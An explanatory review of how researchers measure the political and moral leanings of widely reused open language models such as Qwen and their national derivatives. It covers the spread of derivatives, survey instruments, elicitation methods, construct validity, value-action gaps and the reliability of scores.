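# Measuring the Political and Moral Values That Shared Base Models Carry Across Cultures

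## Shared base models and the surveys used to question them

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) is, given the text so far. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Some companies keep their weights private and sell access to the model. Others, including Alibaba with its Qwen models and Meta with its Llama models, publish the weights so that anyone can download a model, run it and train it further. Adapting a published model costs far less than training one from scratch, and many developers who want a model for their own country or language start from one of a small number of releases.

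Models' answers to questions about taxes, abortion, religion and obedience to parents often lean one way. If a widely copied model leans, its copies may lean too, including those that a government or company presents as national models. Researchers usually study these leanings by giving the model a questionnaire written for people.

### From raw text to a national model

Development begins with pretraining, in which developers run the network over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code and adjust its weights to make the actual next token more probable. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, they minimise $-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$. This objective does not reward helpful answers. A newly pretrained model continues text, and after a survey question it may well produce another survey question, since questionnaires on the web list questions one after another.

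Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to shape how the model answers. In instruction tuning, they train it on examples of requests paired with good replies. In preference optimisation, people or other models pick the better of two replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce replies like the preferred ones. Developers also train the model to refuse some requests at this stage. A political leaning could therefore enter through the choice of pretraining text or through somebody's judgement of what a good reply is during post-training.

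Strictly, a base model has had only pretraining, but everyday usage is looser. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, list 19 models that Japanese firms made from Chinese ones, and their "base model" column includes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model. They also report that a Japanese government programme has registered some of these adapted models as "domestic base models". The distinction matters here because a developer who starts from a chat model inherits its post-training as well as its pretraining. Below, "base model" always has the strict sense. A parent is any released model, base or chat, that others build on, and a derivative is a model built from a parent.

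Developers make derivatives of a base model in several ways. Continued pretraining keeps the original objective but changes the text, for instance to a large body of Japanese. Fine-tuning is a general term for further training on a smaller, chosen set of material, often requests and replies. Many developers freeze the parent model's weights and train only an adapter, a small correction added to those weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, a common kind of adapter (rank 16) learns about 131,000, under one per cent. Other derivatives need no further training. Quantisation, for example, stores the same weights at lower precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Here, "local fine-tuning" means further training that serves one country, region or language, including continued pretraining on local text.

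AI Singapore, a national programme, produces a family of models called SEA-LION for the languages of Southeast Asia. In November 2025 it released Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, and the technology news site TechNode reported, citing foreign media, that the programme had switched SEA-LION from Meta's model family to Qwen. According to Alibaba Cloud's own account, *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance* (2025), the parent model was Qwen3-32B, from a family that Alibaba had pretrained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. The partners trained it further on more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, and post-training used material in Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. The regional text amounts to roughly 0.3 per cent of the parent's pretraining data. Most of a national model's training data can therefore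 come from elsewhere, but the parent's leanings may not survive, since late training can change a model's answers a good deal.

### How far a few parents have spread

Most open models are hosted on Hugging Face, a public website where developers upload weights for others to download. On 4 August 2025, Ito and Takaguchi found 333 Qwen models there, which together had about 444 million downloads and 5,125 fine-tuned derivatives.

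*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) provides the fullest comparison by country for 2026. It tracks about 1,500 prominent language models and assigns each to the region where its developer is headquartered. By its count, Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025.

| Origin of the model | Cumulative downloads by March 2026 | Growth over one year | Share of new derivatives, February 2026 |
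|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.15 billion | 11.9-fold | 70% |
| United States | 723 million | 4.1-fold | about 26% (the remainder) |
| Europe | 163 million | 2.5-fold | 4% |

Qwen accounts for nearly all derivatives built on Chinese models. In February 2026, 69 per cent of all new derivatives had a Qwen parent, compared with 11 per cent for Meta's models. Two years earlier, Qwen's share was 1 per cent.

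Counts of Qwen's derivatives vary with the definition. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring review, counted more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 when including every model with a Qwen tag. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's August report, gives 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), reported that Qwen's total had passed 170,000 by December. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to Rai (2026) in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*.

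The earlier figure of 5,125 is much smaller partly because it includes only fine-tuned models. A breakdown on Hugging Face of 134,553 Qwen derivatives includes 94,320 adapters, 28,908 fine-tuned models and 9,564 quantised copies. The distinction matters for a study of values because a quantised copy has had no new training, so there is little reason to expect new opinions in it, while a fine-tuned model may differ greatly from its parent.

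It is also hard to assign a model to one country. In *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 cites Hugging Face's summer review, which found that most open models above 100 billion parameters (weights) released in the United States in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese models, and that some were only converted for particular hardware.

Downloads are a poor proxy for use. Lambert and Brand explain that Hugging Face counts any request to the server that holds a model's files as a download. Much of that traffic comes from bots and from automated software tests that repeatedly fetch the same small model. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, give the example of OPT-125M, an old and tiny model that hardly anyone uses but that a popular software package fetches every time its developers test their code. The count can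 also understate use, because a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers from its own machines adds only one download.

To better estimate real adoption, Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models more than a year old. Their data cover image and speech models as well as text models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, China had 17.1 per cent of downloads and the United States 15.8 per cent, a far narrower gap than in the raw totals. Unaffiliated individuals had 33.8 per cent. The largest single uploader, with 16.4 per cent, was an online community that repackages other developers' models, so much of the supply that looks independent derives from the same few parent models.

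A model with more downloads does not always have more fine-tuned derivatives. The most downloaded Qwen model in Ito and Takaguchi's data, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had 105 million downloads, nearly a quarter of the Qwen family's total, and 115 fine-tuned derivatives. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a quarter as many downloads but 207 fine-tuned derivatives.

Lambert and Brand partly defend download counts, which they find correlate strongly with their other usage data. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to models, Chinese models' share of the text processed by leading open models rose from 2.8 per cent to over 70 per cent in 14 months. The regional trend therefore looks sound, but the ranking of developers is less certain. DeepSeek and Xiaomi led on OpenRouter in January 2026, while Meta, despite hundreds of millions of downloads, had dropped out of the monthly top ten. Longpre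 and colleagues distrust OpenRouter's data too, because they consider its users and selection of models unrepresentative. Neither downloads nor OpenRouter usage measures how many people ask a derivative about politics.

### The questionnaires

Researchers who want to know where such a model leans have mostly borrowed their questions from five places.

The World Values Survey is an academic project that has interviewed national samples in more than a hundred countries, in waves since 1981. Respondents say whether "most people can be trusted" or whether one needs to be very careful in dealing with people, and they rate how justifiable abortion and homosexuality are on a scale from 1 to 10. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of the survey's questions to compute two dimensions, one running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival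 to self-expression. Plotting countries on these dimensions gives the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, on which researchers have since placed OpenAI's GPT models alongside countries. Two of the ten questions, on how happy respondents are and whether they have ever signed a petition, fit a language model poorly.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, regularly surveys opinion in dozens of countries on the economy, foreign powers, religion and democracy. A typical question asks whether the economic situation in the respondent's country is very good, somewhat good, somewhat bad or very bad. In 2023 Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic combined Pew's global questions with some from the World Values Survey into GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions with the answers people gave in each country. Researchers can use the set to compare a model's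 distribution of answers directly with a country's. If 60 per cent of Turks choose an option and a model gives it a probability of 20 per cent, the two are far apart on that question. Durmus and colleagues averaged the distances between distributions over the questions to estimate which countries' opinions a model's answers most resemble.

The Political Compass is a website, online since 2001, that asks respondents whether they agree or disagree, mildly or strongly, with 62 propositions such as "The freer the market, the freer the people". There is no neutral option. The test places respondents on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. Papers on the politics of language models have used it heavily, probably because it is short and readers recognise its chart. Its operators have not published the scoring weights or provided a representative human sample with which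 to compare a model's position.

Shalom Schwartz, a social psychologist, built the Portrait Values Questionnaire to measure ten basic values, including security, tradition, achievement, power and benevolence. Each item describes a person instead of asking about a value in the abstract, as in "It is important to him to be rich", and respondents rate on a six-point scale how much that person is like them. Schwartz's theory arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Researchers can therefore check whether the answers form this circle, as well as looking at the averages. Answers that do not form it are hard to interpret as values in Schwartz's sense.

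The Moral Foundations Questionnaire was developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists, who hold that moral judgement rests on a few distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In one half, respondents rate how relevant considerations such as "whether or not someone suffered emotionally" are to deciding whether something is right or wrong, and in the other they rate their agreement with moral statements. Among Americans, liberals tend to score higher on care and fairness, while conservatives tend to score more evenly across all five, so researchers have used the questionnaire to infer a model's politics as well as its morals. A 2023 revision split fairness into equality and proportionality.

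### Getting an answer out of a model

A human respondent ticks a box. With a model the researcher must choose between sampling text and reading probabilities.

To sample, the researcher sends the question and lets the model write a reply, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the network gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the probability of drawing it at temperature $T$ is proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, so a low temperature concentrates the draws on the most likely tokens and a high one spreads them out. Repeating the question many times gives a distribution of answers. With 100 replies and a true share of 75 per cent for one option, the estimate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Sampling shows what a user would see, including refusals and evasions, but someone then has to code the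 free text, and the coding rule affects the results.

Researchers can read a model's answer probabilities directly, without generating a reply. They label the options A, B and so on, present the question, and record the probability the model gives each letter as the next token. Suppose that on the question about trust, a model gives A (most people can be trusted) a probability of 0.45 and B (one must be careful) 0.15. The remaining 0.40 lies on other tokens, such as the "I" that would open a sentence about having no personal opinions. Researchers usually discard the remainder and rescale, $q_k = p_k / \sum_j p_j$, which gives A 0.75 and B 0.25. The method is fast and exact, and it works on base models, whose sampled text may never answer the question. It requires access to the probabilities, which open weights always provide and commercial services often do not. Its weakness is that rescaling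 hides how often the model would decline to answer, which is about two times in five in this example.

### Two comparisons

With a questionnaire and a way of getting answers, a researcher can ask whether two models lean differently, such as Qwen3-32B and the SEA-LION model built on it, or whether one model leans differently when questioned in Thai than in English. In both cases, published work often moves quickly from a gap in scores to a claim about values.

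Suppose the derivative rates itself 0.6 points closer to the man who wants to be rich, on the six-point scale, than the parent does. Regional training may have changed how the model treats wealth. It may equally have made the model more likely to pick whichever option comes first on every item, or less likely to refuse, so that the average now includes replies that the parent withheld. A gap between languages could also arise because the Thai word for "rich" carries more disapproval than the English one, because the Thai phrase for "somewhat like me" sits at a different point on the scale, or because the model reads Thai less well and chooses answers nearer the middle. Any of these could produce a gap of 0.6, and the gap alone does not identify the cause. Survey researchers face the same problem with human populations, so before they compare two countries' averages, they look for evidence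 that the questionnaire works the same way in both.

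## What it means for a model to hold a value

Even a score free of these errors needs interpretation. When a model calls military rule "very bad", the answer might be evidence of how it usually replies to that question, how closely it resembles a population, a tendency that also shapes what it writes for users, or its knowledge of what people tend to say. Researchers use the word "value" for all four, and evidence of one often isn't evidence of another.

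### One answer about military rule

Respondents to the World Values Survey rate having the army rule the country on a four-point scale from "very good" to "very bad". A hypothetical chat model picks "very bad" nearly every time. When a user asks about public opinion, it correctly reports that many Indians disagree, since pollsters have repeatedly found substantial support for army rule in India. When an Indian user later says that politicians have ruined her state and that the army should take over, and asks for help with a letter to a newspaper, the model writes her a persuasive one.

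"Very bad" is the model's default answer, the one it gives when neither the user nor a developer has asked for a particular view. A researcher can establish this by asking the question many times under stated conditions, and the letter does not refute it. Below, a model's "value prior" means the political or moral leaning shown in its default answers. Default answers matter in themselves because people do ask chatbots such questions.

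A score can also describe how closely a model's answers resemble the spread of answers in a population. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compute this from the earth mover's distance (EMD), the least movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other, where shifting an answer to the neighbouring option counts as one step. For a question with $N$ options, the resemblance between a model's distribution $p$ and a population's distribution $q$ is

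$$a(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{EMD}(p,q)}{N-1}$$

so identical distributions score 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that 25 per cent of a population call army rule very good, 30 per cent fairly good, 15 per cent fairly bad and 30 per cent very bad. For a model that always answers "very bad", 25 per cent of the answers must move three steps, 30 per cent two steps and 15 per cent one step. The distance is 1.5 and the resemblance 0.5. A model that picks among the four options at random scores 0.97, although it has no view of the army at all.

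In Schwartz's theory, values are broad goals that guide people's choices across situations. A model with a disposition against military rule would therefore also show it outside the questionnaire, for instance when it summarises the history of a coup or advises a student who admires a general. The persuasive letter is only weak evidence against such a disposition, because a model trained to be helpful may argue for almost anything on request. A better test would be to request many letters on both sides and check whether those favouring elected government contain better arguments or fewer warnings.

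The model's report about Indian opinion shows knowledge of what others believe. A researcher can check the report against survey results, and a model may correctly report that a view is common without giving that view as its own. Knowledge and default answers become easy to confuse when a researcher tells the model to answer as an average Indian would. If it then picks "fairly good", it is using its knowledge of Indians to play a role. Training a model on such prompts may improve its knowledge of a country without changing its default answers.

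### The dispute over human constructs

A construct is an unobserved quality, such as concern for security or support for redistribution, that psychologists measure through a set of questions. Psychologists developed their constructs to explain differences between people, and researchers disagree about whether the same constructs describe anything in a language model.

One argument that models hold values is that their choices are coherent. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety had models choose between many pairs of outcomes. A utility function, which gives each outcome a single number, fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, and the team concluded that value systems in a meaningful sense emerge as models grow. Another argument is that models answer related questionnaire items consistently. According to Song, Choi and colleagues (2025),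 in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, both Serapio-García and colleagues and Lee and colleagues treat similar scores on items about the same trait as evidence of stable dispositions. A third argument assumes that questionnaire scores predict a model's output. Value questionnaires predict how people behave in a range of situations, and Song and colleagues attribute much of the interest in giving them to models to the hope that they would predict models' behaviour too.

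A model need not feel anything to hold a value in this sense. In their review of the field, *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use "construct" for a systematic pattern in a model's responses and make no claim about experience or sentience. They consider the measurement useful in practice whatever a model is, because people increasingly talk to models and rely on them.

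Those who doubt the transfer dispute the same premises. Song and colleagues argue that consistent answers may only show that a model recognises what an item is about. Questionnaire items contain strong verbal cues, and a model that recognises several items as questions about power can give the socially approved answer to each without having any tendency that would affect its other writing. When Song and colleagues rewrote items to make their subject less obvious, the models' answers to items on the same construct became less consistent. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Value Portrait* that the standard questionnaires have probably appeared in training data, so a model's answers may also be consistent because it is reproducing a familiar pattern.

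A deeper objection is that "values" may not mean the same thing in a model as in a person, an issue Ye and colleagues call construct equivalence. The item "It is important to him to be rich" describes a goal that may guide years of a person's work, but a model earns and spends nothing. They add that psychologists assume traits are fairly stable, while a model's answers can change with the prompt. They say it is still debated whether the questionnaires capture real patterns in models or sophisticated mimicry of human text.

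Coherent choices are weaker evidence that a model holds a value than they seem, because the model could have a consistent habit that appears only when somebody asks it to choose between two outcomes. Ye and colleagues' definition requires only a systematic pattern, which largely answers the objection that models have no goals. But the pattern must also hold outside the questionnaire. Both sides should therefore judge a score by whether it predicts the model's other behavior, since a score that predicts nothing else only records default answers.

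### Choosing responses that people with a value endorse

To run that test, researchers need situations in which a given response reliably expresses a given value. They usually have annotators or another model label the value in each text. Han and colleagues distrust such labels because annotators record what they associate with a value, which may differ from what people who hold it think. They had people rate how similar texts from two existing datasets were to their own thoughts, then compared the ratings with the raters' values. Only 5 per cent of the items from one dataset and 10 per cent from the other matched the value on the label.

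Their own dataset, Value Portrait, starts from 104 real questions that people had put to chatbots, posted on Reddit or sent to the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five different responses to each question, giving 520 items. An average of 46 people rated each item on a six-point scale for how similar the response was to their own thoughts. The 681 raters also completed a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. Han and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the similarity ratings for each item and the raters' scores on each of the ten values. They treat an item as measuring a value if this correlation is at least 0.3 and statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. A response about moving house can therefore measure security without mentioning safety, if people who care about security tend to agree with it.

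The samples are small for so many comparisons. Comparing 520 items with ten values gives 5,200 correlations. If none of them were real, about 4 per cent, or roughly 220, would fall above 0.3 or below −0.3 by chance in samples of 46. Han and colleagues found 549. A sizeable minority of the links may therefore be due to chance, which would add noise to every score built on them. The raters answered in English and had limited ethnic diversity, so the links may not hold in other cultures.

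Han and colleagues asked 44 models to rate how similar each response was to their "own thoughts". Most models scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction and low on power, achievement and tradition. The questions are more lifelike than those of a standard questionnaire, but the ratings are still self-reports.

### Whether questionnaire answers predict what a model writes

Song and colleagues removed the self-report. They gave eight open models the Value Portrait questions as ordinary requests and computed how probable each model made each prepared response. Suppose that $n$ questions have at least one response linked to a given value, and that $m_i$ is the mean log-probability of the linked responses to question $i$. The model's score for that value is

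$$V = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n}{n}$$

so a question with several linked responses counts no more than a question with one. This ranks the ten values by what the model tends to write. They compared the ranking with those from two versions of Schwartz's questionnaire, with 40 and 21 items. The two questionnaires agreed well with each other, with an average rank correlation of 0.74, but their correlations with the writing-based ranking averaged only 0.31 and 0.28. Individual models differed widely. Qwen2.5-72B reached 0.72 with the longer questionnaire, while Qwen3-30B came out slightly below zero. In all eight models, power ranked higher in the writing-based profile than in the 40-item questionnaire, as one would expect if models disown power when a question names it openly.

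The method has its own weaknesses. A longer response has a lower total probability, whatever its content, though the gap between the two kinds of agreement remained when Song and colleagues divided by length. GPT-4o wrote the prepared responses, and another model might never write them. To check this, Song and colleagues had each model write ten responses to every question, then ranked these and the five prepared ones by probability. The highest-ranked prepared response had a median rank of fourth, so the prepared responses are plausible for these models.

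Song and colleagues also tested people, which may be the most informative part of the study. They found that the original raters preferred the responses that matched their value profiles, including raters whose data had not been used to establish the links. This result is statistically significant, but that does not mean the relation is strong. Still, people's questionnaire answers were related to their preferences in the situations, and in several of the models that relation was weak or missing.

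*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared more ways of answering. It gave 5,144 situations to 35 configurations of open models, 20 of them chat or instruction-tuned and 15 base. Each configuration rated prepared responses one at a time, then chose between pairs of them shown in both orders, and then wrote a short answer without seeing any options. Other models judged which values the written answers expressed. Each configuration also completed the 40-item Schwartz questionnaire.

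Across the 14 configurations with enough data, the median rank correlation between questionnaire and free-text profiles was 0.04. Chetvergov and colleagues treat this figure as descriptive because the questionnaire's portraits and the situations cover different subjects. Another reason for caution is that poor scoring of the text pushes a correlation towards zero even when the model is perfectly consistent. Their main scoring method found no value in almost half of the free answers, and it picked the same leading value as an alternative method in only 31 per cent of cases. Three human annotators who labelled 200 answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

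Ratings, choices and free text agreed more closely when the situations were the same. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.43 between ratings and free text, and 0.50 between choices and free text. The free-text scores therefore cannot be pure noise, although the same scoring model helped build all three profiles and may have made them look more alike. Chetvergov and colleagues do not treat any of these figures as proof of a shared profile, because no configuration met their requirement for usable value scores in all four sets of situations.

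In one example, GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, gave different answers about a divorce depending on how it was tested. It gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network, but consistently chose another response in paired comparisons. When it wrote its own answer, it recommended getting a divorce lawyer, making a plan and gathering resources. An average of the three value profiles would not describe any of these replies.

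The clearest positive result is that ten of the 17 configurations that gave usable ratings and choices reliably tended to choose the response they had rated higher. The typical rate was about 73 per cent, against 50 per cent by chance, with ties counted as half. This supports the coherent-choices argument within tasks that present ready-made options. The configurations also strongly preferred their own earlier answers to the prepared ones, with a median of 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1. This looks like a stable preference, though a model may simply favour text in its own style. All ten configurations whose ratings reliably predicted their choices were instruction-tuned. Only one of the 15 base configurations gave enough ratings and choices to compare, so the disposition reading remains almost untested for base models in the strict sense.

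Three other teams tested values against something closer to action. Shen and colleagues asked models 206 questions from the World Values Survey and had GPT-4-turbo write everyday scenarios with opposing courses of action. In one scenario, for the question about the importance of family, a spouse suggests moving elderly parents into the home, and the person either prepares a room or proposes an assisted living facility. Each model rated both actions. The correlation between a model's survey answers and its ratings was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, though it reached about 0.4 for two Qwen models and was negative or indistinguishable from zero for some smaller models. The models rated a fictional person's actions and took none themselves, so these correlations still compare one kind of stated opinion with another.

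A different Shen led the second study, *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025). The team asked models whether they agreed with each of 56 values in 132 contexts, such as health in Nigeria, and then had them choose between an action that fits the value and one that goes against it. The match between statements and actions, measured as an F1 score where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. These scores overstate the mismatch because the team coded disagreement with a value as the outcome to detect, so F1 gives no credit for the many cases in which a model agreed with a value and acted on it. GPT-4o-mini's statement and action conflicted in 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or 15 per cent.

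In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) had models play fictional characters who answered Schwartz's questionnaire and then decided how many coins, from zero to ten, to give a beggar. With the most stable models, characters who scored higher on benevolence and universalism gave more, and those who scored higher on power and achievement gave less. All the correlations were weak. The strongest, for benevolence in a Mixtral model, was below 0.3. The experiment tests whether a model can keep a character consistent, so it provides little evidence about the values of a model that has no role to play. The models are also old now.

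Psychologists have documented for decades that people also fail to act on their stated values, so low correlations alone do not settle whether a model holds values. A single human decision depends on much besides values, so a questionnaire should predict an average over many decisions better than any one of them. Song and colleagues did average over many situations, and the relation was still weak for most models. The evidence therefore supports at most a narrow disposition reading, in which some models have preferences that carry over from ratings to choices between the same responses. It does not justify using a model's Schwartz scores to predict what it will write for users.

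It might be possible to compare models' values even if each model's scores change between settings. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, gave twenty models a series of choices between two defensible actions. They report that the models' ranking stayed roughly the same across topics and assigned roles, even though scores moved by more than 20 per cent of the scale. So a model that is more secular than another in one setting may be more secular in most. But every item had two fixed options, so the study doesn't show whether the ranking would hold in free writing.

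### Advice on personal dilemmas

A model's values would matter most to users in the advice it gives. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, collected 840 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to ten dilemmas, with users from ten countries. In one, a newly married woman's husband expects her to give up her career. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while ageing parents need care. Two other models scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than a figure for the user's country derived from the World Values Survey. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, but the advice for Japan was 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey figure.

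The judge models add both random noise and any bias they share. Their scores correlated at only 0.575, and no human rated the answers. For two equally good judges with correlation $r$, the reliability of their average is $2r/(1+r)$, or 0.73 here, so about a quarter of the variation in the averaged scores is noise. This noise largely cancels out over 840 answers, but shared bias does not, and the correlation between the judges does not measure it. If both scored every answer half a point too individualist, the true gap would be 0.26. The scoring prompt also told the judges which country the user came from, so they may have marked the same advice differently for a Nigerian and a German.

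The survey figures are a bigger problem than the judges. For India on the dilemma about the wife's career, the paper's text gives 2.08 but its table gives 1.00, which changes the gap for a typical answer from 1.82 to 2.90. The table puts several countries at exactly 1.00 or 5.00, which Jeripity Venkata explains as the ends of the survey's answer scale. But a national average can only reach the end of a scale if every respondent chooses that end, so the calculation probably stretched the differences between countries. Japan is at 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas, where no advice could be more individualist than the survey, and Nigeria is at or near 1.00 on the same four. The scale therefore accounts for part of the Japanese reversal, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes in the models, and part of the large Nigerian gap. The question numbers also look wrong. The audit uses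 questions 45 and 71 for divorce and for deference to a manager or doctor, but in the survey's seventh wave question 45 is about respect for authority and question 71 is about confidence in the government.

The scores before subtraction are more useful. Answers to American users, whose prompts named no country, averaged 4.23. When the prompt was in English and the user named one of the other nine countries, the average fell to 3.71. If the judges' scores are reliable, the models leaned towards individualist advice, but less so for users from other countries. The difference could come from the models' information about those countries, whether accurate or not. Likewise, a user who calls military rule a good idea might receive different advice if she mentions that she is Indian, even though the model's default answer has not changed.

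### Resemblance to people within and between countries

Most comparisons with human populations use national averages, which can hide large differences between citizens. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten commercial models with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey from 29 European countries and Israel. They asked each model each question 20 times in English and kept its most frequent answer. To score a respondent's alignment with a model on a question, they divided the distance between the two answers by the number of options and subtracted the result from 1. They then averaged over questions to get one score for each person and model. This score measures how close a person's answers are to the model's most frequent ones, but not how much the model's own answers vary.

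Average alignment ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 across models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, but it tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. The comparison also leaves out eight questions, many of them on controversial topics, because at least one model never answered them.

Wightman and colleagues found that a respondent's country predicted 7.3 per cent of the variation in individual alignment with Mistral Large, 27.8 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15 and 22 per cent with the other eight models. Country predicted at least about as much as 15 personal characteristics combined, including education, income, occupation and religion. Country and these characteristics together predicted between 28 and 43 per cent. On average, Swedes were closest to the models and Bulgarians furthest, with a difference of 0.09. Muslim respondents were 0.05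 further away than Protestants, and people with more education or comfortable incomes were closer than others. The national differences hardly changed when the researchers reweighted each country's sample to give all countries the same social make-up.

Most of the variation therefore lies between people in the same country. A model with "Swedish values" would be close to the average Swede but still differ from many Swedes. The result also depends on the questions. On the 21 Schwartz items alone, country was a much weaker predictor for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, both in absolute terms and relative to personal characteristics. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to questions on concrete public issues reflect a country's political climate and media. The same national model could thus look well adapted on one set of questions and hardly adapted on another.

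None of these alignment scores measures how well a model knows what people in a country believe. Han and colleagues come closer by telling GPT-4o to answer as a member of various social groups and comparing its answers with data from the European Social Survey. GPT-4o scored 0.58 points higher on tradition when answering as a man than as a woman, whereas women in the survey scored 0.11 points higher than men. Its left-wing and right-wing answers differed by 0.74 points on hedonism, compared with 0.03 points among the survey's respondents. These errors could come from false beliefs about the groups or from exaggerating the differences while playing a role. A researcher could separate the two by asking the model directly what share of each group gives each answer.

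## How stable a model's answers are

In psychology, reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement under equivalent conditions gives the same result. A survey score is worth interpreting only if its reliability is high. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the intended interpretation of a score, for instance that a high score indicates a secular outlook.

A score must be reliable to be valid, but reliability is not enough. A model that answers "1" to every question is perfectly reliable, but we can't learn its views on religion or abortion from those answers. If a model's score moves by two points between runs, a two-point gap between two models is no evidence that they differ. In classical test theory, reliability $r$ is the share of the variation in scores that does not come from random error, and a score cannot be expected to correlate with any other measure above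 $\sqrt{r}$. With a reliability of 0.49, the limit is 0.7. Some of the weak correlations between questionnaire answers and free writing may therefore come from unreliable scores in either measure.

Repeating a question is easier with a model than with a person, who may remember the last answer. Deciding which conditions count as equivalent is harder. Sampling a second answer to the same prompt surely counts, and replacing "an average person" with "a typical person" probably does too. It is less clear whether using a friendlier tone or asking for reasons counts, since people also answer differently when an interviewer presses them.

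Many researchers set the temperature to zero, so the model picks its most probable token every time. This makes the answer repeatable but hides how close the choice was. A model that gives one option a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.45 will choose the first on every run, and a trivial change in wording may make it choose the second.

### Placing GPT models among countries

The best-known attempt to locate models among human populations is *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; final version 2024). The researchers first rebuilt the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map from 393,536 survey responses. They reduced ten survey questions to two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of questions that capture most of the variation. The two dimensions capture 39 per cent of the variation in people's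 answers, so two respondents at the same point on the map can still give quite different answers.

Tao and colleagues then asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the ten questions and applied the same weights to the answers. They told each model it was "an average human being" and allowed only a number or an option in reply. For every model except GPT-3, they averaged over ten versions of this description, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen". They ran each version once, at a temperature of zero.

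All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All the models leaned towards self-expression values, but they differed more on the traditional–secular dimension, where newer models showed no consistent trend. When the prompt named a country, GPT-4o's average distance from that country fell from 2.42 to 1.57, but for Finland it rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Even the prompt without a country gives the model a role to play, so these positions mix the model's value prior with its picture of an average person.

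Tao and colleagues saw no systematic effect of the ten descriptions. But the descriptions are near-synonyms, and the researchers acknowledged that they had not tested wording comprehensively.

### Twelve models and thirty wordings

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (August 2026), Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the exercise with twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. They kept the ten descriptions and added a friendly and a combative version of each, making thirty wordings. The friendly versions include phrases like "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and the combative ones are worded as demands for a direct and candid answer. Separately, they asked each model each question ten times in a single wording, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random draws.

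They computed three standard deviations. For a given model and question, $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the spread of the answers across the ten seeds and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ the spread across the thirty wordings. The third, $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$, is the spread of the twelve models' average answers to that question. The noise-to-signal ratio is

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

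If a model's answers vary by 0.3 across seeds and 0.9 across wordings, and the models' averages vary by 1.0, the ratio is (0.3 + 0.9)/1.0 = 1.2. When this ratio is above 1, a single answer from the model varies more than the models differ from each other, and Nguyen and Ahmad advise against drawing cultural conclusions from such an answer.

The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 model–question pairs for which it could be computed, or 42 per cent. The median was 0.87 and the maximum 5.56. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six questions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two, so a larger model is not necessarily steadier. Among the questions, abortion had the highest median, at 1.38, and qualities to encourage in children had the lowest, at zero.

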